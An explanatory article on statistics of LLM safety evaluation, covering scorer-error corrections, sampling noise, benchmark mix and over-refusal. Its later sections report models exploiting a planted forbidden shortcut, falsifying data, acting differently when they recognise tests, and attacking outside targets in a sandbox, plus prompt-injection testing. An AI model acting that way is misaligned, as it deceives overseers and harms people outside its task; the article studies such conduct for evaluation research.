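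Suppose a scorer flags 16% of all responses as harmful. In a random sample of 200, it flags 34 (17%), but human raters judge only 6 (3%) to be harmful. The scorer's rate is therefore 14 percentage points too high in the sample, and the corrected harm rate for all responses is 16% − 14% = 2%.

This works whatever the pattern of the scorer's mistakes, as long as the sample is random. It fails if a developer reuses the sample for a model with a different harm rate, because the balance of misses and false alarms changes. Rogan and Gladen's formula survives such a change, as Lee and colleagues point out, but not a change in sensitivity. In the two hypothetical cases above, correcting the fine-tuned model's harm rate with human labels from the original model would give these results, leaving sampling noise aside:

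| | True harm rate | Flagged share | Rogan–Gladen, old labels | PPI, old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant sensitivity | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| Falling sensitivity | 30.0% | 22.4% | 21.9% | 23.2% |

With a new random sample from the fine-tuned model, both methods would give the true rate in both cases.

Plain PPI has a weakness of its own, which is that it trusts a bad scorer as much as a good one. The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and lets the scorer adjust them by a weight $\lambda$:

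$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{q} - \hat{q}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the harm rate that people found in the sample, and the bracket is the share the scorer flagged in the full set minus the share it flagged in the sample. A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the scorer. For a scorer as poor as the one in the first hypothetical case, the best weight at a harm rate of 2.5% is about 0.13. The estimate in the example would then be 2.9%, close to the 3% from people alone.

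Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, plain PPI is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula unless the scorer is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, they also show that the best-tuned version of PPI is as precise as any standard method can be under the same assumptions. They tested the methods on three sets of Chatbot Arena comparisons, using human votes for 10% of each set. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan and Gladen's formula, out of a possible 100.

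But 10% of each set was only 41 to 49 votes, and the usual formula gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide from those votes alone. The judges in this test did little better than guessing, so they seem to have added nothing useful. PPI++ does at least as well as human labels alone when the sample is large, but with a few dozen labels it also has to estimate the best weight from them.

### What a good scorer is worth

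Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula that shows how much a scorer can add. With unlimited automated scores, the best of these methods multiplies the variance of the human-only estimate by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scorer's verdicts and the human labels:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{(s+c-1)^2\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

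At a harm rate of 2.5%, the scorer with $s = c = 0.858$ has a $\rho^2$ of about 0.09, so it makes 200 human labels as informative as 220. A scorer with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a $\rho^2$ of about 0.67, which makes them as informative as 600. For an already safe model, choosing a better scorer can therefore save far more human work than choosing a better statistical method.

Shen and colleagues also propose constrained maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the harm rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make all the human labels and automated scores most probable. With few labels, it can give implausible values for sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. The constrained method restricts each of these two rates to a range that the human labels support. For example, if people label 20 responses as harmful and the scorer flags 16 of them, the sensitivity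 must lie between about 67% and 87%. The range narrows as labels accumulate.

The restriction makes the estimate steadier, but it introduces a bias if the true error rate lies outside the range. When harm is rare, an error in the false-alarm rate biases the result much more than an equally large error in the sensitivity (39 times as much at a harm rate of 2.5%). The method also assumes that the people and the scorer judged random responses from the same model, so a developer can't reuse the old model's error rates for the new one.

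One test used safety labels from the PKU-SafeRLHF data for responses from Alpaca-7B, the starting model in the Safe RLHF study, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. Over 1,000 repetitions, the method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods, roughly the improvement that 10% more human labels would give. A second version grouped responses by the judge's confidence and estimated the error rates separately for each group. This lowered the mean squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

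These are useful savings, but Alpaca-7B is an easy case because so many of its responses are harmful. Shen and colleagues caution that a safer model's few harmful responses may provide little information about the judge's sensitivity. The test also estimated one model's harm rate, not the difference between two models' rates.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, found that keeping only the most accurate scorers can waste information when human-checked answers are available. On RewardBench 2, using all 174 reward models and learning how far to trust each gave better probability estimates than using the best five. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time can help, because reversing its verdicts makes it right 70% of the time. The experiments tested judgments of which of two responses was better, and the approach depends on each scorer's mistakes staying the same, but fine-tuning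 may change them.

### Sampling noise in human ratings

Even with a perfect scorer, a measured harm rate has sampling noise because it covers only some of the responses a model could give. If $n$ independent responses have a harm rate of $p$, the standard error of that rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For two models with separate samples, the standard error of the difference in harm rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

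Annotators for Kim and colleagues rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's, with 200 responses from each model. The standard errors are 1.64 and 1.78 points, which combine to 2.42. SafeDPO's lead is therefore 1.1 points with a 95% margin of error of 4.7, so the data are compatible with anything from a deficit of 3.6 points to a lead of 5.8. It would take about 3,700 responses from each model to reduce the margin of error to 1.1 points. Both models gained more than 50 points over the SFT model, which is far larger than the sampling error.

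This calculation treats the 200 responses as independent, but they came in pairs, two for each of 100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to a prompt once will often do so again, so the second response adds less information than a response to a new prompt. If a model gives $k$ responses to each prompt and their verdicts have a correlation of $r$, the effective number of responses is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

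If verdicts on responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, ten responses to each of 50 prompts provide only as much information as 78 independent responses. In Kim and colleagues' study, the margin of error would grow from 4.7 to 6.7 points if both responses to a prompt always received the same verdict. The five annotators' labels for each response should not be treated as independent either. Doing so for all 1,000 labels would cut the margin to about 2 points, which would still be larger than SafeDPO's lead.

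A simple remedy is to average the verdicts for each prompt, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Clusters of related prompts, such as translations of one request or variations on one template, also belong in one average. With a fixed budget for human labels, new prompts usually reduce noise more than extra responses to old ones.

### Comparing models prompt by prompt

Using the same prompts for both models reduces the noise, because a difficult prompt tends to raise both harm rates and so partly cancels out of the difference. Kim and colleagues give the counts for such a comparison, with the unified cost model as the scorer and one response per prompt:

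| | Safe RLHF safe | Safe RLHF unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO safe | 701 | 72 |
| SafeDPO unsafe | 9 | 16 |

Only the 81 prompts on which the models differ affect the lead, which is (72 − 9)/798, or 7.9 points. If $b$ and $d$ are the two counts of differing prompts and $N$ is the total, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + d - \frac{(b-d)^2}{N}}$$

Pairing the results by prompt gives a margin of error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 for two separate sets of prompts. Matching that precision without pairing would take about 35% more prompts. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the lead measured by the cost model, but the margin of error doesn't include the cost model's mistakes. The human ratings aren't affected by those mistakes but are much noisier.

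Prediction-powered inference can combine the strengths of both, because it works on the gain directly. The developer scores both models on all the prompts, and people label both models' responses to a random subset of those prompts. Suppose the scorer measures a gain of 36 points on the full set. On the subset, it measures 35 points and people measure 49, so the scorer is 14 points too low. Adding those 14 points to the full-set gain gives a corrected gain of 50 points. The developer calculates the standard error from the differences on each prompt to account for the pairing. The method doesn't assume that the scorer makes the same mistakes on both models.

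None of these margins includes variation between training runs. Kumar and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds, and for one model the harm rate after ordinary DPO had a standard deviation of 10.3 points on one benchmark. Their published error bars cover this variation but not the choice of prompts or the judge's errors. Kim and colleagues also repeated their training three times, and Safe RLHF's average cost varied nearly five times as much between runs as SafeDPO's. Human ratings of one model from each method can show which of those two models is safer, but a claim about the methods requires ratings of models from several training runs.

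## Why the gain differs from one benchmark to another

Two benchmarks can show very different safety gains for the same pair of models, even when both use plenty of prompts and a good scorer. This happens because fine-tuning removes some kinds of harm more thoroughly than others, and benchmarks differ in their mix of requests and their rules for what counts as safe.

### Adding up the categories

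Sort a benchmark's prompts into categories of harm. Let $w_k$ be the share of prompts in category $k$, $\Delta_k$ the true fall in the harm rate there, and $s_k$ and $c_k$ the scorer's sensitivity and specificity on that category. If the scorer is equally accurate on both models, it measures each fall multiplied by $s_k + c_k - 1$, the factor from the correction formula, so

$$\text{measured gain} = \sum_k w_k\,(s_k + c_k - 1)\,\Delta_k$$

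Suppose fine-tuning lowers the harm rate by 40 points on requests about violence and by 10 points on requests for financial advice. The scorer judges violence well, with a factor of 0.9, but has a factor of only 0.3 on financial advice, a subject on which LLM judges often disagree. Here are the gains on two benchmarks that mix these requests differently:

| | 80% violence, 20% financial advice | 20% violence, 80% financial advice |
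|---|---|---|
| From violence | 0.8 × 0.9 × 40 = 28.8 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 40 = 7.2 |
| From financial advice | 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4 |
| **Measured gain** | **29.4** | **9.6** |
| **True gain** | **34** | **16** |

The models are the same in both columns. Even with a perfect scorer, the gains on the two benchmarks would differ by 18 points, because the models improved more on violence. The imperfect scorer widens the difference slightly because it detects about 86% of the true gain on one benchmark and only 60% on the other.

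The gains of 34 and 16 both depend on how the categories were weighted, so neither is the true gain. SORRY-Bench gives every category the same number of requests, so legal advice counts as much as terrorism. That is a reasonable way to build a broad test, but users are unlikely to make both kinds of request equally often.

Researchers seldom publish the factor for each category. In their comparison of ordinary and curriculum DPO, Kumar and colleagues also tried three other judges on their human-labelled responses. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often (93%), followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 (91%), Llama Guard 2 (84.5%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (82%). A developer can't tell from an overall agreement rate whether a judge is weak on fraud or on hate speech, and needs to know this to use the formula.

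### Headroom

The harm rate in a category can't fall by more than its starting value. This limit, called headroom, becomes important once a model is fairly safe.

Kumar and colleagues began with "abliterated" models, public versions whose makers had removed the refusal behaviour by editing the model's weights. For one of them, Yi-1.5-9B, these are the harm rates after training:

| Benchmark | Ordinary DPO | Curriculum | Improvement (points) | Share of remaining harm removed |
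|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 17.8% | 6.6% | 11.2 | 63% |
| HEx-PHI | 10.9% | 0.8% | 10.1 | 93% |
| AdvBench | 2.1% | 0.3% | 1.8 | 86% |

On AdvBench, a widely used set of blunt harmful commands, the curriculum could have improved on ordinary DPO by at most 2.1 points. Its improvement there looks trivial in points, but it is larger than on SORRY-Bench as a share of the harm left after ordinary DPO. The team also applied the curriculum to the original releases of its models, which still had their safety training. Those models already produced so little harm that the curriculum could only hold their safety steady or improve it slightly.

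Instructions can also reduce the room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of models working as agents in simulated email, messaging and sales software, where a careless action could leak data or buy something without permission. Without extra instructions, the older GPT-5.6 Sol caused such an outcome in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%, an improvement of 15.4 points. When OpenAI gave both models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% while Astra's barely changed, at 3.0%, so the improvement shrank to 5 points.

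The measured gain can depend more on the choice of "before" model than on anything else. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared released models with abliterated versions, which had been edited to remove refusals, as a stand-in for models that had never had safety training. On harmful English requests, the unsafe rate fell from 83.8% for the abliterated version to 5.4% for the released one with Gemma-3-27B, and from 30.5% to 7.9% with Llama-3.3-70B. The gains are 78 and 23 points, although the two released models are only 2.5 points apart. Most of the difference in gains comes from the abliterated versions, and it may reflect how thoroughly the editing removed refusals as much as how well Google and Meta trained their models.

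### The mix of categories and the training data

To see where the curriculum helped, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort all the training and benchmark prompts into twelve categories. These are six of them, with harm rates pooled across three models:

| Category | Share of training prompts | Share of benchmark prompts | Harm rate, ordinary DPO | Harm rate, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
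| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Privacy violations | 10.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% | 18.7% |

The curriculum's advantage ranges from 4.5 points on privacy to almost 32 on fraud. Across all twelve categories, weighted as in the benchmarks, it averages 16.0 points. A benchmark with the same mix of categories as the training data would have given 12.9 points.

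(The category rates don't quite match the study's main results. They imply an overall harm rate of 5.6% for the curriculum, but its average across the three models was at least 5.9% on every benchmark. They may come from only some of the training runs.)

Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts had a pooled harm rate of 29.7% after ordinary DPO, compared with 16.5% for the rest. Part of the explanation is probably that DPO works less well on subjects that are rare in the training data. But the rare categories may also have had higher harm rates before training, which the breakdown leaves out. Some categories also don't fit the pattern. Requests involving child sexual abuse were under 1% of the training data and produced no harmful responses, while prompts that GPT-4o-mini sorted as "other" or not clearly harmful were over 10% and had a harm rate of 51.8%.

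### Distance from the training prompts

Developers want safety training to work on requests that differ from the training prompts. To measure how much benchmark prompts differ from training prompts, Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. They reported its AUC, the chance that it scores a random benchmark prompt as more benchmark-like than a random training prompt; 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.964 for HEx-PHI, 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.998 for AdvBench, so all three benchmarks are easy to distinguish from the training data, and AdvBench is the easiest.

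If distance alone determined the gain, AdvBench should show the smallest one. These are the harm rates before and after ordinary DPO, with the gain in points:

| Model | HEx-PHI | SORRY-Bench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 92.7% → 22.1% (70.6) | 90.0% → 28.9% (61.1) | 93.8% → 15.6% (78.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.3% → 33.3% (53.0) | 85.3% → 35.2% (50.1) | 94.4% → 45.9% (48.5) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 74.3% → 10.9% (63.4) | 74.2% → 17.8% (56.4) | 73.1% → 2.1% (71.0) |

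AdvBench shows the largest gain for two of the three models. Yi started from nearly the same harm rate on all three benchmarks, so headroom can't explain why its gains differ by almost 15 points. The likely reason is that a classifier can recognize AdvBench prompts by their style. One, for example, asks for a script that can spread malware and compromise computers. A command this blunt may be easy to refuse even if it looks nothing like the training prompts. The order is reversed for Qwen3-8B, but its harm rate on AdvBench varied considerably between training runs.

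A benchmark can also differ from the training data in how the response begins, which is a harder test. In a prefill attack, the tester forces the model to continue from the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. Ordinary DPO lowered LLaMA-3-8B's harm rate under this attack from 88.2% to 41.6%, a gain of about 47 points, compared with 78 on AdvBench. Qwen3-8B gained only 29 points under the attack. The attack's requests differed from AdvBench's, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but they fit the finding that much safety training acts on the first few words of a response and has less effect once those words are already harmful.

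Training methods also differ in how well their safety carries over to unfamiliar data. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained LLaMA-7B on general instructions and safety data using four methods: PPO (a common form of reinforcement learning against a reward model), DPO, KTO (which learns from single responses marked good or bad) and ORPO (which combines imitation of preferred responses with a preference term and needs no reference model). They tested the models' safety on held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the safety training data, and on two other datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. PPO and DPO did best on safety and held up better on the unfamiliar data. ORPO's safety dropped sharply there, and it came last of the four.

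People agreed with the LLM judge on 98.4% of the safety verdicts they checked, but the familiar and unfamiliar tests differ in their reference answers as well as their prompts. The judge often compared a response with a reference answer. These references came from the dataset itself for the familiar test, while Llama-3.1-70B, which was also the judge, drafted those for the unfamiliar tests and people corrected them. DataAdvisor's are particularly detailed and constructive. A model could therefore score lower on an unfamiliar test simply because it had to match better answers. The comparison between methods is more convincing than the size of any one drop, since all four were judged with the same references.

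### What counts as a safe response

Some benchmarks reward refusals and others accept any harmless answer. In this invented example, a model responds to 100 harmful requests:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 20 | 60 |
| Gives a harmless answer without refusing | 40 | 20 |
| Gives a harmful answer | 40 | 20 |

Suppose fine-tuning makes a model refuse 40 more of every 100 prompts, and half of those new refusals replace answers that were already harmless. A refusal benchmark would measure a gain of 40 points and a harm benchmark a gain of 20, even with no scoring errors.

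A harm benchmark and a refusal benchmark can even show changes in opposite directions. If safe-completion training reduces refusals from 60 to 30 and harmful answers from 20 to 10, the harm benchmark shows an improvement and the refusal benchmark shows a decline. OpenAI's main measure is now the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's responses and actions don't violate OpenAI's safety policies.

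A combined safety score can also improve without a fall in the harm rate. Janiak and colleagues' score combines how often a model answers harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones and a broader rating of harmlessness. A model can score better just by refusing fewer harmless requests, which is a real improvement but doesn't lower the harm rate.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The XSTest results from Kim and colleagues, who used GPT-5.1 as the judge, show how much a comparison can depend on harmless prompts:

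| Method | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe preferred response | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

On the unsafe prompts, SafeDPO leads Safe RLHF by 15.5 points, compared with the 1.1 points that human raters found on Kim and colleagues' own test set. The lead would be smaller if a benchmark reported only the share of all 450 prompts handled correctly. Counting a harmless response to an unsafe prompt and an answer to a safe one as correct, SafeDPO would score 93.1% and Safe RLHF 91.3%, a lead of less than two points.

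The order of the two methods depends on the mix. If $u$ is the share of unsafe prompts, SafeDPO scores higher when

$$u + 0.876\,(1-u) > 0.845\,u + 0.968\,(1-u)$$

which is true when $u$ is above about 37%. XSTest is just past that point, at 44%. In a test where only 5% of the prompts were unsafe, Safe RLHF would win by 96.2% to 88.2%. That calculation assumes that all the safe prompts sound alarming, as they do in XSTest, so it exaggerates how often SafeDPO would refuse ordinary requests.

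Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's caution to its training objective, which excludes unsafe responses entirely, whereas Safe RLHF only limits the average cost. This makes SafeDPO more likely to refuse borderline requests. However, greater safety doesn't always bring more refusals. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the curriculum reduced harm more than ordinary DPO did, and the over-refusal rate on XSTest stayed between 0% and 1.1% for all three models.

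### Language

A benchmark in another language can show more harm without showing a different gain. Yoon and colleagues' comparison of released and abliterated models used harmful requests in six languages, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. These are the falls in unsafe responses, in points:

| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.5 | 21.6 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 25.1 |
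| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.4 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.4 | 77.5 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.1 | 72.4 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 65.1 | 70.5 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 315 prompts per language. With samples of that size, the differences in gain between English and the other languages could all be due to chance, at least if we treat the languages as separate samples. But the released Llama model gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of the English requests and 16.2% of the Vietnamese ones, a gap too large to dismiss as chance. Most of this gap does not show up in the gain because the abliterated model was also somewhat less safe in Vietnamese.

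Language had a larger effect on helpfulness. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5-mini choose the more helpful of the two models' responses to harmless prompts that look harmful. The abliterated model's win rate, which they call the "Safety Cost", was 17.5% for Gemma in English and averaged 36.8% in the other five languages. They conclude that safety reduces helpfulness more for people who write in languages other than English.

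The word "cost" is misleading here, because a win rate below 50% means that the judge usually preferred the released model. For Gemma, the released model's advantage was smaller outside English. This could be because safety training did more damage in those languages, or because the editing harmed the abliterated model more in English. The team's checks make the second explanation less likely. On prompts unrelated to safety, the gap between English and the other languages was 6.2 points instead of 19.3. Among responses of similar length, 13.3 points of the gap remained.

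Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, losing less helpfulness outside English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to its safety training not taking effect in other languages, but the harm rates provide little support for this. The released Qwen3 gave unsafe responses to 6.7% of requests in both English and Thai, and to only 3.5% in Chinese. A second experiment supports the explanation better. The team trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in 20,000 examples, which were English safety data for one and ordinary instructions for the other. The safety data reduced helpfulness more in English (57.9%) than elsewhere (41.6%), which suggests that its effects only partly carried over to other languages.

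### When the effects have opposite signs

Some tests with "safety" or "trust" in their description measure such different things that the same training improves one and worsens another. An early demonstration came from Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?* They fine-tuned four small models, three from the Pythia family and Llama-7B, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with either PPO or DPO. These are the average changes relative to the original models:

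| What the test measured | Change |
|---|---|
| Recognizing wrong actions | 31% better |
| Toxic language | almost none |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher |
| Accuracy on a truthfulness quiz | 25% lower |
| Revealing private information | 12% higher |

The models are obsolete, but the design of the tests still matters. In the ethics test, the models judged whether each of 983 actions, all of them wrong, was against human morality. In the bias test, they said whether they agreed with each of 1,152 stereotyped statements. A model that simply became more likely to say "yes" would look more ethical on the first test and more prejudiced on the second. Li and colleagues explain the bias result by suggesting that fine-tuning made the models more inclined to agree with users. This tendency may also account for part of the ethics result, since the test included no innocent actions for which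 "yes" would have been the wrong answer.

Whether a benchmark shows a gain or a loss also depends on where the comparison starts. Most of the increase in bias came from supervised fine-tuning, so a comparison that began just before preference fine-tuning would largely miss it. Toxicity rose slightly during supervised fine-tuning and fell again afterwards. In the training data, an automated detector rated 5.7% of the preferred responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. Imitating the preferred responses therefore taught the models some toxic language, and learning to prefer them over the rejected ones reduced it. A study of preference fine-tuning alone would report a small safety gain that disappears when supervised fine-tuning is included.

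The choice of HH-RLHF may explain why safety improved so little. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check the single-message part of the dataset, and it rated 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe, so most of those pairs contained little information about harm.

### Tests built from difficult conversations

Simple harmful requests no longer separate the leading models. OpenAI's prompt-injection tests measure how well a model resists instructions hidden in a web page or document to take over an agent. The success rate rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The gain was less than four points, but it removed about 94% of the failures. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models rarely fail them.

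For ordinary safety testing, OpenAI uses difficult conversations modelled on real use, called Production Benchmarks, as it did for GPT-5.6. It also uses simulated users who hold extended conversations with the model about subjects such as self-harm and emotional dependence, and who react to its answers. Every message from the model counts in those tests, so a good final answer can't make up for a dangerous one earlier. Other simulated users act as attackers and change their approach when the model refuses.

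Harder tests don't make the results agree. These are scores from two of OpenAI's subject-specific evaluations:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe biological requests, safe responses | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Biological requests with good and bad uses, safe responses | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless biological requests, not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Cybersecurity, chats from real use, safe responses | 98.3% | 97.0% |
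| Cybersecurity, partly artificial agent tasks, safe responses | 98.5% | 99.7% |

Astra is safer on biology but refuses slightly more often. On cybersecurity, it does worse in the chats and better in the agent tasks. The 1.3-point drop in the chats could be chance if there were fewer than about 1,000 of them. Still, someone who read only the biology results would expect an improvement everywhere.

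The size of a measured gain also depends on the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran 1,810 selected prompt-injection attacks. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be $1-(1-p)^{15}$. Solving for $p$ gives about 2.1% and 0.6%. The same improvement is then 18.5 points with 15 attempts and about 1.5 points with one. This conversion is rough because real attacks vary in strength.

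### Why hard tests don't estimate ordinary harm

As with GPT-5.6, error rates on the Production Benchmarks don't represent average traffic. To estimate an overall harm rate, a developer would also need to know how common the benchmarks' difficult conversations are and how the model behaves in other conversations. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in deployment, so the results also don't measure the harm users encounter.

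Selecting prompts that older models failed can also exaggerate the gain. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of all prompts, independently of each other, and each always responds the same way to a given prompt. If a developer builds a benchmark from the old model's failures, the old model fails on 100% of it and the new model on about 5%, a gain of 95 points between two equally safe models. OpenAI acknowledges that older models are expected to score lower on its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) because attackers designed the prompts to defeat those models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that hadn't generated any of Astra's training data. This tests whether the training carries over to new attacks, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair. A developer could reduce the problem by adding prompts that the new model failed and by also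 reporting results on a random sample of prompts.

In OpenAI's tests of coding agents, Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.07 percentage points in one test and 55 in another. The first test used 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's own employees. Each model continued the tasks from the same point in a simulated environment, and an automated monitor flagged actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. The monitor raised serious flags on 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's continuations (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). The second test was deliberately extreme, giving the models very hard hacking tasks with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did.

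The extreme test brings out rare behaviour in relatively few runs, while the simulation gives a better idea of how often problems occur in daily work. But the simulation covers only OpenAI's own staff, and its more than 50,000 tasks produced barely a hundred serious flags. Developers who want to measure very rare harm in ordinary traffic need enormous samples and a monitor with almost no false alarms.

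### Models that recognize tests

A test result is hard to interpret if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. In the simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the cases in which either model had shown suspicion, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. Test recognition is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, though the model may have had suspicions it didn't write down.

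The rates were much higher in tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Astra's output identified the situation as a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest setting. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in only 0.17% of 10,000 runs, compared with 36% of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognized a test and Apollo had only a few days to study it.

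A new model can appear safer only because it recognizes tests more often. Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of cases when they don't recognize a test and never when they do. If the old model recognizes the test in 28% of cases and the new one in 41%, their measured rates of misbehavior are 7.2% and 5.9%. The new model appears 1.3 points safer even though the two would behave identically in use.

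Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks with internet access that appeared to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly prohibited it. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, but the institute doesn't know how much this influenced its behaviour. The institute notes that the result would be much weaker evidence about real attacks if Astra attacked only when it correctly recognized a simulation.

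### Diagnosing two conflicting results

When two benchmarks give different gains for the same fine-tuning, it makes sense to begin with the checks that need no new data:

1. Confirm that both results compare the same two models, with the same instructions and sampling settings. Then check that the difference between the gains is larger than its margin of error.
2. Write down the harm rates before and after for each benchmark. If one started at 4%, it could never have shown a gain of 20 points.
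3. Separate the harmless prompts from the harmful ones. Compare harm rates only on the harmful prompts, and report over-refusal on its own.
4. Score the saved responses from both benchmarks again with one scorer and one definition of harm. If the gains now agree, the original scorers or definitions caused the conflict.
5. Sort both sets of prompts into the same categories and compare the gains within each one. In the example of violence and financial advice, the measured gains are 36 and 3 points on both benchmarks. With equal weights, both would show an overall gain of 19.5 points, so the mix explains the whole conflict.
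6. Have people label responses from both models in each category. Equal weights made the benchmarks agree in that example, but the true gain with those weights is 25 points, and only human labels can reveal the scorer's error.
7. If a category still shows different gains, rewrite some requests from one benchmark in the language or style of the other and run both models again. Also check whether the developer chose either set of prompts because the old model had failed on them, and read the models' reasoning for signs that they recognized one test more often than the other.
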